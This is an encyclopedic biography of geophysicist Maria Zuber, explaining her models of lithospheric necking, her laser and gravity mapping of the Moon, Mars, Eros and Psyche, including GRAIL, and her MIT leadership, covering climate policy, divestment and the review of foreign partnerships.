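# Maria Zuber: planetary geophysicist, MIT research leader and co-chair of President Biden's science council

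## Education, early research and honours

Maria T. Zuber (born 1958) is an American planetary geophysicist who studies the interiors and surfaces of planets and moons through physical measurements such as gravity and topography. She is E. A. Griswold Professor of Geophysics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and an adviser on science and technology policy. She is best known for GRAIL (Gravity Recovery and Interior Laboratory), the two-spacecraft NASA mission of 2011–2012 that mapped the Moon's gravity. As its principal investigator, she was responsible to NASA for the mission's design, conduct and results.

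Zuber earned a bachelor's degree from the University of Pennsylvania in 1980 and a doctorate from Brown University in 1986. She worked at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, joined Johns Hopkins University in 1991 and moved to MIT in 1995. She headed MIT's Department of Earth, Atmospheric and Planetary Sciences from 2003 to 2012 and was vice president for research from 2013 to 2024, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Maria T. Zuber*. In 2013 President Obama appointed her to the National Science Board, which sets policy for the US National Science Foundation and advises the President and Congress. She chaired the board from 2016 to 2018. In 2021 President Biden made her co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), whose members come mainly from outside government.

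### Degrees and the doctoral problem

Zuber studied astronomy at Pennsylvania and added geology in her final year. By her own account in Smithsonian magazine's *This Scientist Seeks Out the Secret History of Other Worlds*, she was drawn to planets after watching Voyager's pictures of Jupiter in a bar while at college. Planetary science attracted her because it was a young field in which one could still ask very broad questions.

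She went on to Brown for a master's degree (1983) and a doctorate (1986), both in geophysics. Her supervisor, E. M. Parmentier, recalled in The Brown Daily Herald's *Maria Zuber ScM’83, PhD’86, P’11 selected for top science position* that she became interested there in what geophysics can reveal about Earth and other planets. Her thesis, *Unstable Deformation in Layered Media*, included an application to planetary lithospheres, the stiff outer shells of planets. Deformation is unstable when a small irregularity in the shell grows instead of fading away.

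Rock near the surface is cold and breaks, while deeper rock is hot and flows over millions of years. In a summary printed in the Lunar and Planetary Institute's *Conference on Heat and Detachment in Crustal Extension on Continents and Planets* (1985), Zuber and Parmentier modelled this as a strong layer of thickness h resting on weaker material, and calculated what happens when both are stretched. The mathematics is nearly the same for squeezing, which is easier to picture.

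A perfectly flat, uniform layer of rock would only shorten and thicken under compression, but real layers have slight bends. At a bend, the compressive force no longer runs straight through the layer and pushes the bend further out of line. Very short waves grow slowly because the stiff layer would have to bend sharply, and very long ones because much of the weaker surrounding rock would have to move. Waves of some intermediate length grow fastest, so the layer buckles into folds of roughly equal width.

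Stretching acts on the layer's thickness instead. A thin spot carries the same pull through a smaller cross-section, so the stress there is higher. Hot rock flows at a rate proportional to the stress raised to a power n, which is near 3 in laboratory experiments on minerals at high temperature. With n = 3, 10 per cent more stress produces about 33 per cent faster stretching. The thin spot therefore thins faster than the rock around it, the stress on it rises again, and a neck forms.

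The regular spacing of the necks needs a further step, and Ricard and Froidevaux (1986), in *Stretching Instabilities and Lithospheric Boudinage*, explained it clearly. An undulation on one face of the layer sets up a flow that reaches the opposite face. Depending on the wavelength, that flow reinforces the undulation or cancels it, much as a wave reflected from a mirror reinforces or cancels the incoming one. For a strong, almost perfectly plastic layer buried in weaker rock, the main preferred wavelength λ is about four times the layer's thickness:

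λ ≈ 4h

An irregularity grows exponentially with stretching, by a factor of exp(qε), where q is the growth factor for its wavelength and ε is the amount of stretching. In Ricard and Froidevaux's example, q is 9 and the stretching is 50 per cent, which gives exp(4.5), or about 90. A 10-metre irregularity would then reach 900 metres, although the theory holds strictly only while the undulations are small. Zuber and Parmentier plotted q against wavelength and took the peak of the curve as the dominant spacing.

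A geologist who knows the ratio of spacing to thickness can use the calculation in reverse, measuring the spacing on the surface to work out the thickness of an unseen layer. The weak point is the ratio, which Ricard and Froidevaux found doubles when the top of the strong layer is the ground surface, because gravity holds the topography down. A spacing of 40 kilometres would then imply a layer 5 kilometres thick instead of 10. The behaviour of the rock also matters. In Zuber and Parmentier's calculations, a layer that flows by the power law gave rift zones about twice as wide as a plastic layer did.

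The method can also fail outright. If the layer's strength is small compared with the pressure of its own weight (density times gravity times thickness), no necks form. If stretching starts at an existing hot or weak zone wider than the dominant wavelength, the width of that zone controls the width of the rift, so the rift's width gives no information about the layer beneath.

### Two spacings in the Basin and Range

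The Basin and Range Province of the western United States was a natural place to try the idea. Stretching has broken the region into long mountain ranges about 40 kilometres apart, separated by flat basins. On a larger scale, geologists have mapped "tilt domains" in which the blocks of crust between faults all lean the same way. Stewart (1980), in *Regional tilt patterns of Late Cenozoic basin-range fault blocks, western United States*, put the average tilt of the ranges in Nevada and Utah at about 15 to 20 degrees, which indicates that the Great Basin has stretched by 20 to 30 per cent.

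An earlier model with a single strong layer, roughly 10 kilometres deep, had already produced spacings of 25 to 60 kilometres, which fits the ranges, but it did not explain a larger pattern. Zuber, Parmentier and Fletcher (1986), in *Extension of continental lithosphere*, explained that pattern by adding a layer. Experiments on rock and the depths of earthquakes indicated that continents have a strong upper crust and a strong upper mantle with a weak lower crust between them. Because of its different composition, mantle rock is still strong at the temperature where crustal rock starts to flow easily.

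With two strong layers, growth can peak at two wavelengths. The three geophysicists matched the shorter spacing, produced by necking of the upper crust, to the individual basins and ranges, and the longer one, produced by necking of the upper mantle, to the width of the tilt domains. A Bouguer gravity anomaly of similar width supported the second match. This is the variation in gravity that remains after correcting for the height of the land and the rock that forms it, so it indicates differences in density at depth. Ricard and Froidevaux gave the anomaly's wavelength in Nevada as about 200 kilometres. In the model, the spacings depend mainly on the thickness of the strong layers, while the contrast in strength between layers controls how vigorously the necks grow.

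In the model, short-wavelength necking leaves the boundary between crust and mantle almost flat, as seismic surveys of the region had found it. The model also offsets the greatest stretching of the lower crust from the greatest stretching above it, so the lower crust shears sideways. Zuber and colleagues proposed this shearing as a possible origin for the region's gently sloping faults, which are hard to explain because faults in stretching crust usually start out steep.

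The authors claimed only that plausible layers give spacings consistent with the observed ones, which was as much as the evidence supported. Ricard and Froidevaux found that up to five preferred wavelengths longer than 30 kilometres may overlap in a similar three-layer lithosphere, so a match with two of them is not a strong test. In *Spectral analysis of topography and gravity in the Basin and Range Province* (1987), Ricard, Froidevaux and Simpson suggested that the 200-kilometre pattern at depth dates from an early phase of extension. If so, the two patterns need not have formed at the same time.

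Later work weakened the explanation of the shorter spacing. Brittle rock becomes stronger with depth because the weight above clamps its fractures shut, but Zuber and Parmentier had given their brittle layer a uniform strength. In *What controls graben spacing and morphology?*, Montési, Behn and colleagues (2006) reported that necking grows very slowly when the calculation includes this increase. They favoured the view that localization, the tendency of deformation to concentrate on faults, controls fault spacing in the upper crust. Necking of the whole lithosphere remained one possible explanation for the longer spacing.

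Part of this revision came from Zuber's group. She supervised Montési's MIT doctoral thesis, *Localization instability and the origin of regularly-spaced faults in planetary lithospheres* (2002), which treated fault spacing as a guide to the structure of the lithosphere. The mechanism had changed, but spacing still grew in proportion to the thickness of the strong or brittle layers, and inferring structure from spacing depends on that relationship.

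Estimating a planet's interior from the pattern on its surface was most useful where no one could set out seismometers. Radar images of Venus show ridges and troughs at two scales, 10–20 kilometres and 100–300 kilometres. In *Constraints on the lithospheric structure of Venus from mechanical models*, Zuber (1987) inferred from these features that the crust was roughly 5 to 30 kilometres thick and that its temperature rose by no more than 25 degrees Celsius per kilometre of depth. The sixfold range in thickness is a loose constraint, but better measurements of surface height and gravity could tighten it.

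### Posts and honours

Zuber's work shifted mainly to measurement at Goddard, where she went as a postdoctoral researcher. The radar mapping project she worked on there ended after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and she turned to lasers instead. She then moved to Johns Hopkins and later to MIT. By the time she became head of department in 2003, she had worked on experiments at the Moon, Mars and the asteroid Eros.

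Members of the National Academy of Sciences elected Zuber to join them in 2004, in recognition of her original research. The Geological Society of America gave her its G. K. Gilbert Award in 2007 for contributions to fundamental problems in planetary geology. Both honours came before GRAIL launched, so they must rest on her earlier theory and mapping. In 2012 the American Geophysical Union awarded her the Harry H. Hess Medal, which recognises research on the constitution and evolution of Earth and other planets. In 2019 she received the Gerard P. Kuiper Prize, which the Division for Planetary Sciences of the American Astronomical Society awards for a lifetime's contribution to the field.

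In 2012 Zuber received the James R. Killian Jr. Faculty Achievement Award, the highest honour that the MIT faculty gives to one of its own members. The colleagues who award it come from every discipline at the institute.

### Two "firsts"

Biographies of Zuber nearly always say that she was the first woman to lead a science department at MIT. MIT's *Maria Zuber* ties this to her years as head of Earth, Atmospheric and Planetary Sciences, and NASA and the White House's *Maria T. Zuber* repeat it. None of them offers separate evidence, so the claim rests on MIT's account of its own history. MIT is a reasonable authority on this, but the claim covers only its science departments.

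The other claim concerns NASA, and its wording varies. MIT's page calls Zuber the first woman to lead a NASA spacecraft mission. That is too broad, if only because Eileen Collins commanded a space shuttle flight in 1999. Among robotic missions, Fiona Harrison of the California Institute of Technology is a closer rival. U.S. News & World Report named both women to its list of America's best leaders in 2008. MIT News' *Zuber named to list of 'best leaders'* described Zuber as "one of the two first women to head major space missions", and JPL's *Magazine Honors a Star of NuSTAR* (2008) introduced both women as principal investigators, Zuber of GRAIL and Harrison of NuSTAR.

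Zuber was the first woman to serve as principal investigator of an entire NASA robotic planetary mission, GRAIL. NASA's *Maria Zuber* describes her as the first woman to lead a robotic planetary mission for the agency. She had already been principal investigator for instruments or experiments on several spacecraft, but GRAIL was the first whole mission she led. The claim covers only planetary missions, so it excludes NuSTAR, an X-ray telescope in Earth orbit.

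Claims that Zuber was the first woman in a role are worth checking, because at least one published claim was wrong. In August 2016, Smithsonian magazine corrected its profile of her, which had called her the first woman to chair the National Science Board.

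## Mapping planets with lasers and gravity

The height of a planet's surface and the strength of its gravity constrain its interior more directly than the spacing of its ridges and troughs does.

A laser altimeter finds the height of the ground by timing a laser pulse from a spacecraft to the surface and back. If the round trip takes a time t and c is the speed of light, the distance to the ground is ct/2. An extra metre of distance adds less than seven billionths of a second. The distance is not yet a height, because the spacecraft itself rises and falls along its orbit. Radio tracking from Earth supplies its position relative to the planet's centre of mass, and for a pulse fired straight down:

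radius of the planet at that point = spacecraft's distance from the centre − ct/2

Any error in the orbit therefore goes directly into the map.

The same tracking can measure gravity. Extra mass below a spacecraft changes its speed, which shifts the frequency of its radio signal. As NASA's *GRAIL Free-Air Gravity Map for the Cover of Science* (2013) explains, a perfectly smooth, uniform Moon would give a map of a single colour, and the real variations come from both a bumpy surface and a lumpy interior. Topography makes it possible to separate the two. A broad plateau of height h and density ρ adds a pull of about

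Δg = 2πGρh

where G is the gravitational constant. For a plateau 1 kilometre high made of lunar rock at 2,560 kg/m³, that is 0.0011 m/s², less than a thousandth of the Moon's surface gravity. If the measured excess is smaller, something light lies underneath, such as a thick root of crust pushing down into the denser mantle. If it is larger, something dense does. What remains after the subtraction is the Bouguer anomaly, which Zuber had already used in the Basin and Range.

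### The Moon, Mars and Eros

Clementine, a mission of the US Ballistic Missile Defense Organization with scientific support from NASA, mapped the Moon from February to May 1994. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built its laser instrument, and Zuber worked on the analysis. She and David E. Smith of Goddard, her collaborator on all the missions described here except Psyche, turned the laser ranges into a global map. *Clementine 1 Lunar Gravity 1.0* (Lemoine, Smith and colleagues, 1996) lists her among the four producers of the mission's gravity data.

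The laser fired nearly half a million times, but the detector registered only 19 per cent of the shots, and many of those detections were noise. Zuber and her colleagues filtered them by using the statistical roughness of planetary surfaces to predict how much the ground could plausibly rise or fall between neighbouring shots. This left 72,548 valid ranges. In *Topographic Mapping of the Moon*, Zuber and Smith (1996) found that the Moon departs from a sphere by up to about 8 kilometres, with both the highest and the lowest ground on the far side. Near-side heights typically differ from the best-fitting sphere by only 1.4 kilometres. The instrument returned little data beyond 78 degrees latitude, so the map's polar regions were interpolated.

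The Lunar Orbiter Laser Altimeter, which NASA launched in 2009, provided better coverage. Zuber was its deputy principal investigator, under Smith. According to NASA's *Lunar Orbiter Laser Altimeter* (2024), the instrument has three to five times the vertical accuracy of its Martian predecessor.

That predecessor was the Mars Orbiter Laser Altimeter. NASA lost the first with the Mars Observer spacecraft in 1993 and flew another on Mars Global Surveyor. Smith was principal investigator of both, according to The Planetary Society's *David Smith*. Zuber belonged to the science team and led its study of the planet's interior.

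In *Internal Structure and Early Thermal Evolution of Mars from Mars Global Surveyor* (2000), Zuber, Solomon and colleagues subtracted the pull of the topography from the planet's gravity and attributed the remainder to variations in the thickness of a crust of uniform density. In their model, the crust averages 50 kilometres thick and ranges from 3 kilometres beneath the Isidis impact basin to 92 kilometres in the Syria Planum region. It thins from south to north, then stays at roughly 35 to 40 kilometres under the northern lowlands.

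The team inferred heat flow from a different quantity, the thickness of the outer shell that stays strong over geological time. Rock weakens at around 650 degrees Celsius, so a thin shell indicates that hot rock lay near the surface when mountains or lava loaded the shell. The shell was at most about 20 kilometres thick under the ancient southern highlands but more than 100 kilometres thick under the younger Tharsis volcanoes, which fits a cooling planet. Yet even the thin southern shell implied less heat flow than most models of early Mars required. The missing heat must have escaped elsewhere, and the team suggested the northern lowlands, where later activity had erased the earliest record. They reached this conclusion by elimination, without a direct measurement of early heat flow there.

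The crustal model also rested on assumptions. Hikida and Mizutani (2001), in *Reexamination of Mars' Internal Structure*, objected that the grounds for its densities and its average thickness of 50 kilometres were unclear. There was some support for the average. A much thinner crust would leave no crust under the Isidis basin, unless the northern crust was denser than assumed. In a much thicker crust, the warm lower layer would probably have flowed and evened out the difference in thickness between north and south. Seismic measurements by NASA's InSight lander later gave an average between 24 and 72 kilometres, which is compatible with the model but also with thinner or thicker crusts.

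On NEAR Shoemaker, which orbited the asteroid Eros in 2000 and 2001, Zuber led the laser rangefinder team, as Malin Space Science Systems' *Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous (NEAR) Mission and Instrument Description* records. The instrument could distinguish distances 31 centimetres apart, according to a conference abstract by Zuber, Smith and colleagues (2000). The team used it to test whether Eros has the same density throughout, since the asteroid's centre of volume and centre of mass would coincide if its density were uniform. Laser ranges give the asteroid's shape, and hence its centre of volume, while tracking the spacecraft gives its centre of mass.

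The centre of mass of the asteroid Eros very nearly coincides with the centre of its shape. From more than 16 million laser range measurements, Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2001) derived a shape consistent with almost uniform density. *Eros* (2002), which used camera images to measure the shape separately, put the two centres within 52 metres of each other on a body whose radius varies from 3.1 to 17.7 kilometres. Zuber's team concluded that Eros is a consolidated body shaped mainly by collisions. Uniform density does not prove that Eros is solid rock, since an evenly cracked asteroid would also have uniform density.

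### How GRAIL measured lunar gravity

The Moon keeps one face towards Earth, so no station on Earth can track a spacecraft directly while it is behind the Moon. Japan's Kaguya mission used a relay satellite to solve this problem, but the best maps before GRAIL still resolved only blocks 36 to 54 kilometres across. GRAIL used two spacecraft that tracked each other, as the GRACE mission had already done at Earth.

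NASA launched the two spacecraft on a single rocket on 10 September 2011. The mission cost about $496 million. The spacecraft entered lunar orbit on 31 December and 1 January, and 27 manoeuvres then placed them one behind the other in a nearly circular polar orbit, averaging 55 kilometres above the ground. As the Moon turned beneath this orbit, they passed over its whole surface. The primary mapping ran from 1 March to the end of May 2012.

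A radio link at 32 gigahertz measured how fast the distance between the two craft was changing. When the leading craft approached a dense region, the extra gravity pulled it forward and the gap widened. After passing the region, the leading craft slowed while the trailing craft was still speeding up, and the gap closed. Mission controllers varied the separation between 82 and 218 kilometres to change how sensitive the measurements were to small and broad features.

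Thruster firings, the pressure of sunlight, gas escaping from the spacecraft and the effects of relativity also contributed to these changes, so the analysts had to correct for them. They then described the gravity field as a sum of spherical harmonics, which are wave patterns on a sphere. Patterns of higher "degree" have finer waves, and the smallest block that a map can resolve is about π times the Moon's radius divided by the map's highest degree. A computer predicts the changes in separation from a trial field, compares them with the measured ones and adjusts the strength of each pattern to reduce the mismatch. The first published GRAIL map went to degree 420, so it could resolve blocks 13 kilometres across and had about 177,000 adjustable numbers.

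Zuber, Smith and colleagues reported in *Gravity Field of the Moon from the Gravity Recovery and Interior Laboratory* (2013) that the mismatch in relative speed was generally 0.02 to 0.05 micrometres per second, two to five times better than the mission required.

A simplified example shows how small that is. Suppose a sphere of rock 10 kilometres in radius is centred 15 kilometres below the surface and is 240 kg/m³ denser than its surroundings. Its extra mass, M, is about 1.0 × 10¹⁵ kg. A coasting spacecraft conserves energy, so its speed changes by about the change in gravitational potential divided by its orbital speed, here 1,654 m/s. The potential due to the extra mass is GM/r, where r is the distance to the sphere's centre.

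- The leading craft, 55 kilometres above the surface and directly over the sphere, is 70 kilometres from its centre. The potential there is about 0.96 m²/s².
- The trailing craft, 200 kilometres behind, is about 212 kilometres from the centre, where the potential is about 0.32 m²/s².
- The difference, 0.64 m²/s², divided by 1,654 m/s gives a change in relative speed of about 0.39 millimetres per second.

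This illustration assumes a flat surface and doesn't model the real orbit, but the signal is roughly 8,000 to 20,000 times the mismatch that Zuber and her colleagues reported.

Finer features are much harder to detect because their gravity weakens quickly with height. For 13-kilometre blocks, the signal at 23 kilometres above the surface is about 2,000 times as strong as at 55 kilometres. The two craft therefore flew an extended mission closer to the surface. *Density Structure of the Von Kármán Crater in the Northwestern South Pole-Aitken Basin* dates this mission from 30 August to 14 December 2012 and gives its mean height as 23 kilometres. Both craft were then low on fuel, and controllers crashed them into the Moon on 17 December.

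### A broken crust

Zuber and her colleagues found that topography accounts for 98.5 per cent of the Moon's gravity signal at scales from 17 to 68 kilometres, a closer match than on any of the rocky planets they compared it with. The match implies that few strong contrasts in density remain beneath the surface at those scales. The team's explanation was that impacts had fractured and mixed the crust thoroughly enough to even out its density.

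The close match also let researchers calculate the density of the crust, the one unknown left in the plateau formula once they had heights from the lunar laser altimeter and gravity from GRAIL. Wieczorek, Neumann and colleagues (2013), in *The Crust of the Moon as Seen by GRAIL*, obtained 2,550 kg/m³ for the highlands, well below the value most researchers had assumed. Without pores, the same rock would have a density of about 2,900 kg/m³, so about 12 per cent of the upper crust is empty space.

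The lower density, combined with seismic readings from the Apollo landing sites, gave an average crustal thickness of 34 to 43 kilometres. *Revised Thickness of the Lunar Crust from GRAIL Data* puts this at 10 to 20 kilometres less than several earlier estimates, but Scientific American reported that new analyses of the Apollo data had already lowered the estimate to around 45 kilometres.

Because the Moon's crust is rich in aluminium, a thick crust would imply that the whole Moon is richer than Earth in aluminium and other refractory elements, which condense at high temperatures. With the thinner crust, Wieczorek and colleagues no longer needed to assume that difference. The result is consistent with the theory that the Moon formed from material that a giant impact threw out from Earth, but does not prove it.

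GRAIL's map also showed long, straight anomalies, which the team interpreted as dikes (sheets of magma that solidified underground). Astronomy's *GRAIL creates most accurate Moon gravity map* describes them as among the oldest features on the Moon.

Gravity alone cannot determine how mass is arranged at depth. In the worked example, a sphere half as wide with eight times the density contrast would produce exactly the same signal. A geologist could reject the smaller sphere because no likely lunar rock is that dense, but would know this from evidence other than gravity. Composition and porosity are also hard to tell apart, since either can make rock lighter. *Requirements for gravity measurements on the anticipated Artemis III mission* (2020) describes three ways density could vary with depth that look almost identical from orbit, and proposes that a gravity reading on the surface could distinguish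 them.

Later researchers have refined the single porosity figure of 12 per cent. Izquierdo, Sori and colleagues (2021), in *Lunar Megaregolith Structure Revealed by GRAIL Gravity Data*, compared craters of different sizes and found that their gravity signature changes at a diameter of about 16 kilometres. They inferred that porosity drops abruptly 3 to 5 kilometres down, where debris thrown out by the largest impacts may give way to crust broken in place. *Widespread impact-generated porosity in early planetary crusts* (2022) gives a porosity of 12 per cent for roughly the top 4 kilometres and 4 per cent at a depth of 20 kilometres.

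*Magmatic origin of the Dewar magnetic anomaly* (2026) still starts from the original values, a density of 2,550 kg/m³ and a crust 40 kilometres thick, to look for unusual rock beneath a magnetised patch of the Moon's far side. Zuber also led *Gravity field of the Orientale basin from the Gravity Recovery and Interior Laboratory Mission* (2016), which mapped the Moon's youngest large impact basin at a finer resolution of 3 to 5 kilometres.

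### What the principal investigator decided

GRAIL belonged to NASA's Discovery Program, in which scientists compete by proposing complete missions. A Discovery principal investigator chooses the scientific question, the measurements needed to answer it and the team, all within a cost limit. If money, mass or time runs short, they also decide which scientific aims to protect. NASA chose Zuber's proposal in 2007. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the project and Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft, so Zuber did not direct the engineering day to day.

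Unusually, each GRAIL spacecraft carried only one scientific instrument. The mission also carried MoonKAM, a set of cameras for schools that played no part in the gravity measurements. Zuber's team ran MoonKAM with Sally Ride, the first American woman in space, and her education company, Sally Ride Science. Middle-school pupils chose places on the Moon to photograph and received the pictures to study. GRAIL was the first NASA planetary mission to carry instruments solely for education and public outreach. Ride died in July 2012, and that December NASA named the site where the spacecraft hit the Moon after her.

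### Psyche

Zuber leads the gravity investigation on Psyche, NASA's mission to a metal-rich asteroid of the same name. Lindy Elkins-Tanton is the mission's principal investigator. Scientists want to know whether the asteroid is the exposed core of a small early planet or a body that never melted.

Zuber, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Psyche Gravity Investigation*, cite a preferred density for the asteroid Psyche of 3,780 kg/m³, with an uncertainty of 340. That is too low for solid metal, and an all-metal asteroid would have to be about half empty space. Published estimates of Psyche's mass differ by a factor of four, so the first task is to measure it accurately.

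With only one spacecraft, the team will rely on radio tracking from Earth, accurate to about 0.1 millimetres per second over a minute. This is thousands of times less precise than GRAIL's link but should be enough to map the asteroid's gravity in blocks of about 36 kilometres. A body that melted and then solidified should have fairly regular layers, whereas one that never melted, or that collisions broke apart, would probably be patchier. Because different combinations of porosity and composition can again produce the same gravity, the team plans to combine its map with measurements of the asteroid's shape, magnetism and surface composition.

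The spacecraft left Earth in October 2023 and has since flown past Mars to gain speed. On 28 September 2026 it began firing its electric thrusters almost continuously, pausing weekly to contact Earth, according to JPL's *Pedal to the Metal* (2026). It had used about a third of its xenon propellant by October and was on course to reach the asteroid by the summer of 2029.

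## Running research at MIT and chairing the National Science Board

MIT's president, L. Rafael Reif, appointed Zuber vice president for research in November 2012, while the two spacecraft of GRAIL, the mission she led as principal investigator, were still orbiting the Moon. She took office in 2013. As vice president, she ran the services and enforced the rules under which other people at MIT did their research.

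### What the vice president for research controlled

Zuber's office handled research administration, intellectual property, research integrity, compliance and MIT's research relations with the federal government. She oversaw more than a dozen laboratories and centres that spanned academic departments, including the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Koch Institute for Integrative Cancer Research and the Plasma Science and Fusion Center. She was also responsible for Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre that MIT runs for the federal government.

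In September 2023 Reif's successor, Sally Kornbluth, announced that Zuber would move from vice president for research to presidential advisor for science and technology policy. *Maria Zuber becomes Presidential Advisor; Search for Vice Provost of Research Begins*, in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, reported that Kornbluth was responding to complaints about the burden of research administration. She wanted a senior vice provost, reporting to the provost, to take on that work. The search committee advised her to keep a vice president who reported directly to the president. Kornbluth wrote in *New vice president for research Ian Waitz* that she accepted the advice so that no one would doubt the importance of the job. Zuber took up the advisory post in the meantime, and Waitz succeeded her as vice president on 1 May 2024.

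### The dispute over fossil-fuel shares

Zuber became involved in a public argument over climate policy and MIT's endowment, the invested fund that helps support the university. A student-led group, Fossil Free MIT, petitioned MIT to sell any holdings in 200 fossil-fuel companies, and about 3,400 people at the institute signed. Its members hoped divestment by prominent institutions would stigmatise the industry and prompt action on climate change. In The Tech's *Faculty urge divestment in open letter to Reif* (2015), Professor Ian Condry called divestment the clearest and most powerful statement MIT could make, and argued it should accompany emissions cuts and a carbon tax.

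Boston magazine's *MIT Will Not Divest from Fossil Fuels* reported that three-quarters of the members of a committee Reif had appointed supported targeted divestment. According to the Associated Press' *MIT to fight climate change, but won't divest fossil fuels* (2015), they opposed full divestment because it would barely affect the fossil fuel companies and would end the chance of working with them.

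MIT's leaders rejected even the targeted version in October 2015. In *A Plan for Action on Climate Change*, which Zuber co-signed, Reif, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) argued that the world could not replace its energy system without the companies that run it, and that those companies would collaborate less openly with a university that had joined a campaign of public shaming. They added that divestment would make MIT a partisan when it wanted to bring opposing sides together. Five days earlier, the heads of ten large oil and gas companies had publicly backed limiting global warming to 2°C. Six of the ten belonged to the MIT Energy Initiative, the university's main energy research programme, and MIT's leaders thought they could build on that.

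The two sides disagreed most sharply about whether MIT could divest and still collaborate. Fossil Free MIT thought it could. Reif and his colleagues disagreed, but their section on divestment gives no example of a company that withdrew from research after a university sold its shares. Their case was also weaker against the targeted proposal, which would have let MIT keep shares in many of its research partners. Industry supplied about 65 per cent of the Energy Initiative's research funding, which gave MIT a financial reason to avoid offending the companies whether or not engagement helped the climate, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

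The day after the plan came out, protesters began a sit-in outside Reif's office. About 100 students, staff and alumni took turns over 116 days. Reif asked Zuber to negotiate, and she met the students more than once a week. By then they had narrowed their demand on investments to coal and tar sands companies. They also wanted an ethics committee and a commitment to a carbon-neutral campus before 2040.

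The agreement of 1 March 2016 did not include divestment. MIT News' *Agreement on climate-related action reached by MIT administration and student-led group* sets out what the students obtained instead:

- MIT would treat its target of cutting campus emissions by 32 per cent by 2030 as a minimum, and aspire to carbon neutrality as soon as possible.
- Zuber would chair a new climate advisory committee that included students.
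- The committee would help to develop and publish benchmarks for judging whether engagement with industry was working.
- Zuber would convene a forum on the ethics of climate change.

In The Tech's *Fossil Free MIT ends sit-in after agreement* (2016), Zuber said that MIT had copied its old target from a government recommendation without analysing its own campus, and that the target was too weak for the 2°C goal. She would not promise carbon neutrality because the necessary technology did not yet exist, and she credited the students with the idea of making it an aspiration.

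She was less open about the evidence for engagement. She told InsideClimate News (*MIT Won't Divest, but Students End Protest After Compromise*) that it was already working, because every company MIT had spoken to had a business plan compatible with 2°C or was working towards one. She declined to name the companies, so no outsider could check. Such plans also wouldn't show that MIT had caused them. Zuber recognised this in *An Update on Climate Action* (2016), telling MIT's faculty that the university could not take credit for steps that industry would have taken anyway.

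### The 2021 Climate Action Plan

Zuber led the second plan, *Fast Forward*, with associate provost Richard Lester and dean of engineering Anantha Chandrakasan. *Fast Forward*, published in May 2021, committed MIT to net-zero emissions by 2026 and to eliminating direct campus emissions by 2050. MIT also promised at least 20 faculty posts for people working on climate and sustainability, up to 100 new fellowships, a fivefold increase in solar capacity on campus and three times as many car-charging stations.

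In The Tech's *MIT announces new climate action plan for the next decade* (2021), Zuber described the work under MIT's first climate plan as a "1,000 flowers growing model", in which people contributed whatever suited their skills and nobody coordinated the results. To coordinate the work, the new plan set up a steering committee of senior officers and deans to set priorities and commit money, and a second committee, the Climate Nucleus, to manage the work and report on it every year. The plan also named a person or organisation responsible for each element.

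MIT again declined to divest. Zuber told the newspaper that fossil-fuel companies still supplied a product that operations depended on, and that selling the shares did not seem likely to speed up decarbonisation. She said the practical course was to work with the people who run the present energy economy. MIT did agree to study how a large, varied investment portfolio could reach net zero by 2050. Chandler (2021), in *MIT unveils a new action plan to tackle the climate crisis*, quoted Zuber's hope that the analysis would also help other institutions.

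The 2026 target is easy to misread, because "net zero" lets MIT keep emitting if it pays for equivalent reductions elsewhere. The figures in MIT's *Measuring Climate Impact* (2026) show how much depends on the method of counting. In the 2025 fiscal year the campus emitted 199,708 metric tons of greenhouse gases, measured as carbon dioxide, and 87 per cent of that came from fuel used in MIT's own buildings. There are two ways to credit the university for the solar power it contracts to buy from distant plants:

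| Method | What it counts | Net emissions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual standard | Renewable power, up to a limit set by MIT's electricity purchases | 186,095 tons |
| Impact accounting | Estimated emissions that the solar plants prevent on other power grids | 133,902 tons |

By the usual standard, net emissions were 13 per cent below their 2014 level, a smaller cut than the 24 per cent Chandler had reported in 2021. One reason is that MIT bought less conventional electricity in 2025 than the year before, which reduced the amount of renewable power it could count.

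MIT nevertheless said it was on track. It expected its three renewable projects, including a new wind farm in North Dakota, to prevent more than 200,000 tons of emissions a year by the end of 2026, roughly what the campus emits. That would count as net zero under impact accounting. Under the usual standard, wind power in North Dakota cannot cancel emissions from gas burned in Massachusetts, so MIT would have to buy carbon offsets to reach net zero.

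### What climate policy owes coal communities

Zuber had made a more personal argument about the energy transition in a February 2017 opinion article for The Washington Post, *How to declare war on coal’s emissions* (Zuber, 2017). She called herself "a daughter of coal country". She grew up in Carbon County, Pennsylvania, and both her grandfathers mined anthracite and developed black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. One died of it before she was born. Eastern Pennsylvania had employed more than 180,000 miners in the early 1900s, but only about 2,000 of those jobs remained when she left for college in the 1970s.

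She concluded from this history that burning coal without capturing its carbon dioxide had to end because of the physics of warming. But she also thought the country owed something to the people who had done dangerous work to power its economy. She wrote that new jobs in clean energy might eventually outnumber the lost ones, but that this would not comfort a family whose town had already collapsed.

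Zuber proposed developing technology to capture carbon dioxide from coal plants and store it underground, and finding uses for coal other than burning it, such as making carbon fibre and batteries. She also wanted governments to support economic development in mining areas, help miners move into other industries and protect retired miners' benefits, which she said in MIT News' *3 Questions* included health care as well as pensions.

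Her reasoning implies that the support for workers matters most. She accepted that coal would never fully recover even if the first two ideas succeeded, because natural gas, wind and solar power had become so cheap. Power stations used 91 per cent of the coal in 2015, so the use of coal in new materials would have to grow enormously to replace that demand. She did not say what the support should cost or who should pay for it, but she suggested that such policies might need a champion whom people in coal country trusted, like President Trump.

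### Reviewing foreign partnerships

Zuber also helped to decide when MIT should refuse a partner. In April 2019 she and Lester announced an extra review for "elevated risk" projects, those with funding, work or collaborators in China (including Hong Kong), Russia or Saudi Arabia. The review at first covered large institutional agreements but not smaller projects. It now applies to formal contracts more generally and to some gifts.

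MIT's *Elevated-risk project review process* describes how a proposal moves through the system:

1. A committee of staff with expertise in areas such as law, finance and export control investigates the partner and advises the lead researcher on how to reduce the risks.
2. For a small number of projects, a faculty committee judges whether the work would serve MIT's academic mission.
3. If significant risks remain, the proposal goes to the Senior Risk Group, made up of the vice president for research, the general counsel and the vice provost for international activities. They either approve it with a plan for managing the risks or stop it.

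The reviewers consider whether a project could harm US national security or economic competitiveness, or contribute to violations of human rights. They also have to consider the risk of rejecting the project, including whether MIT would lose benefits it could not easily get elsewhere.

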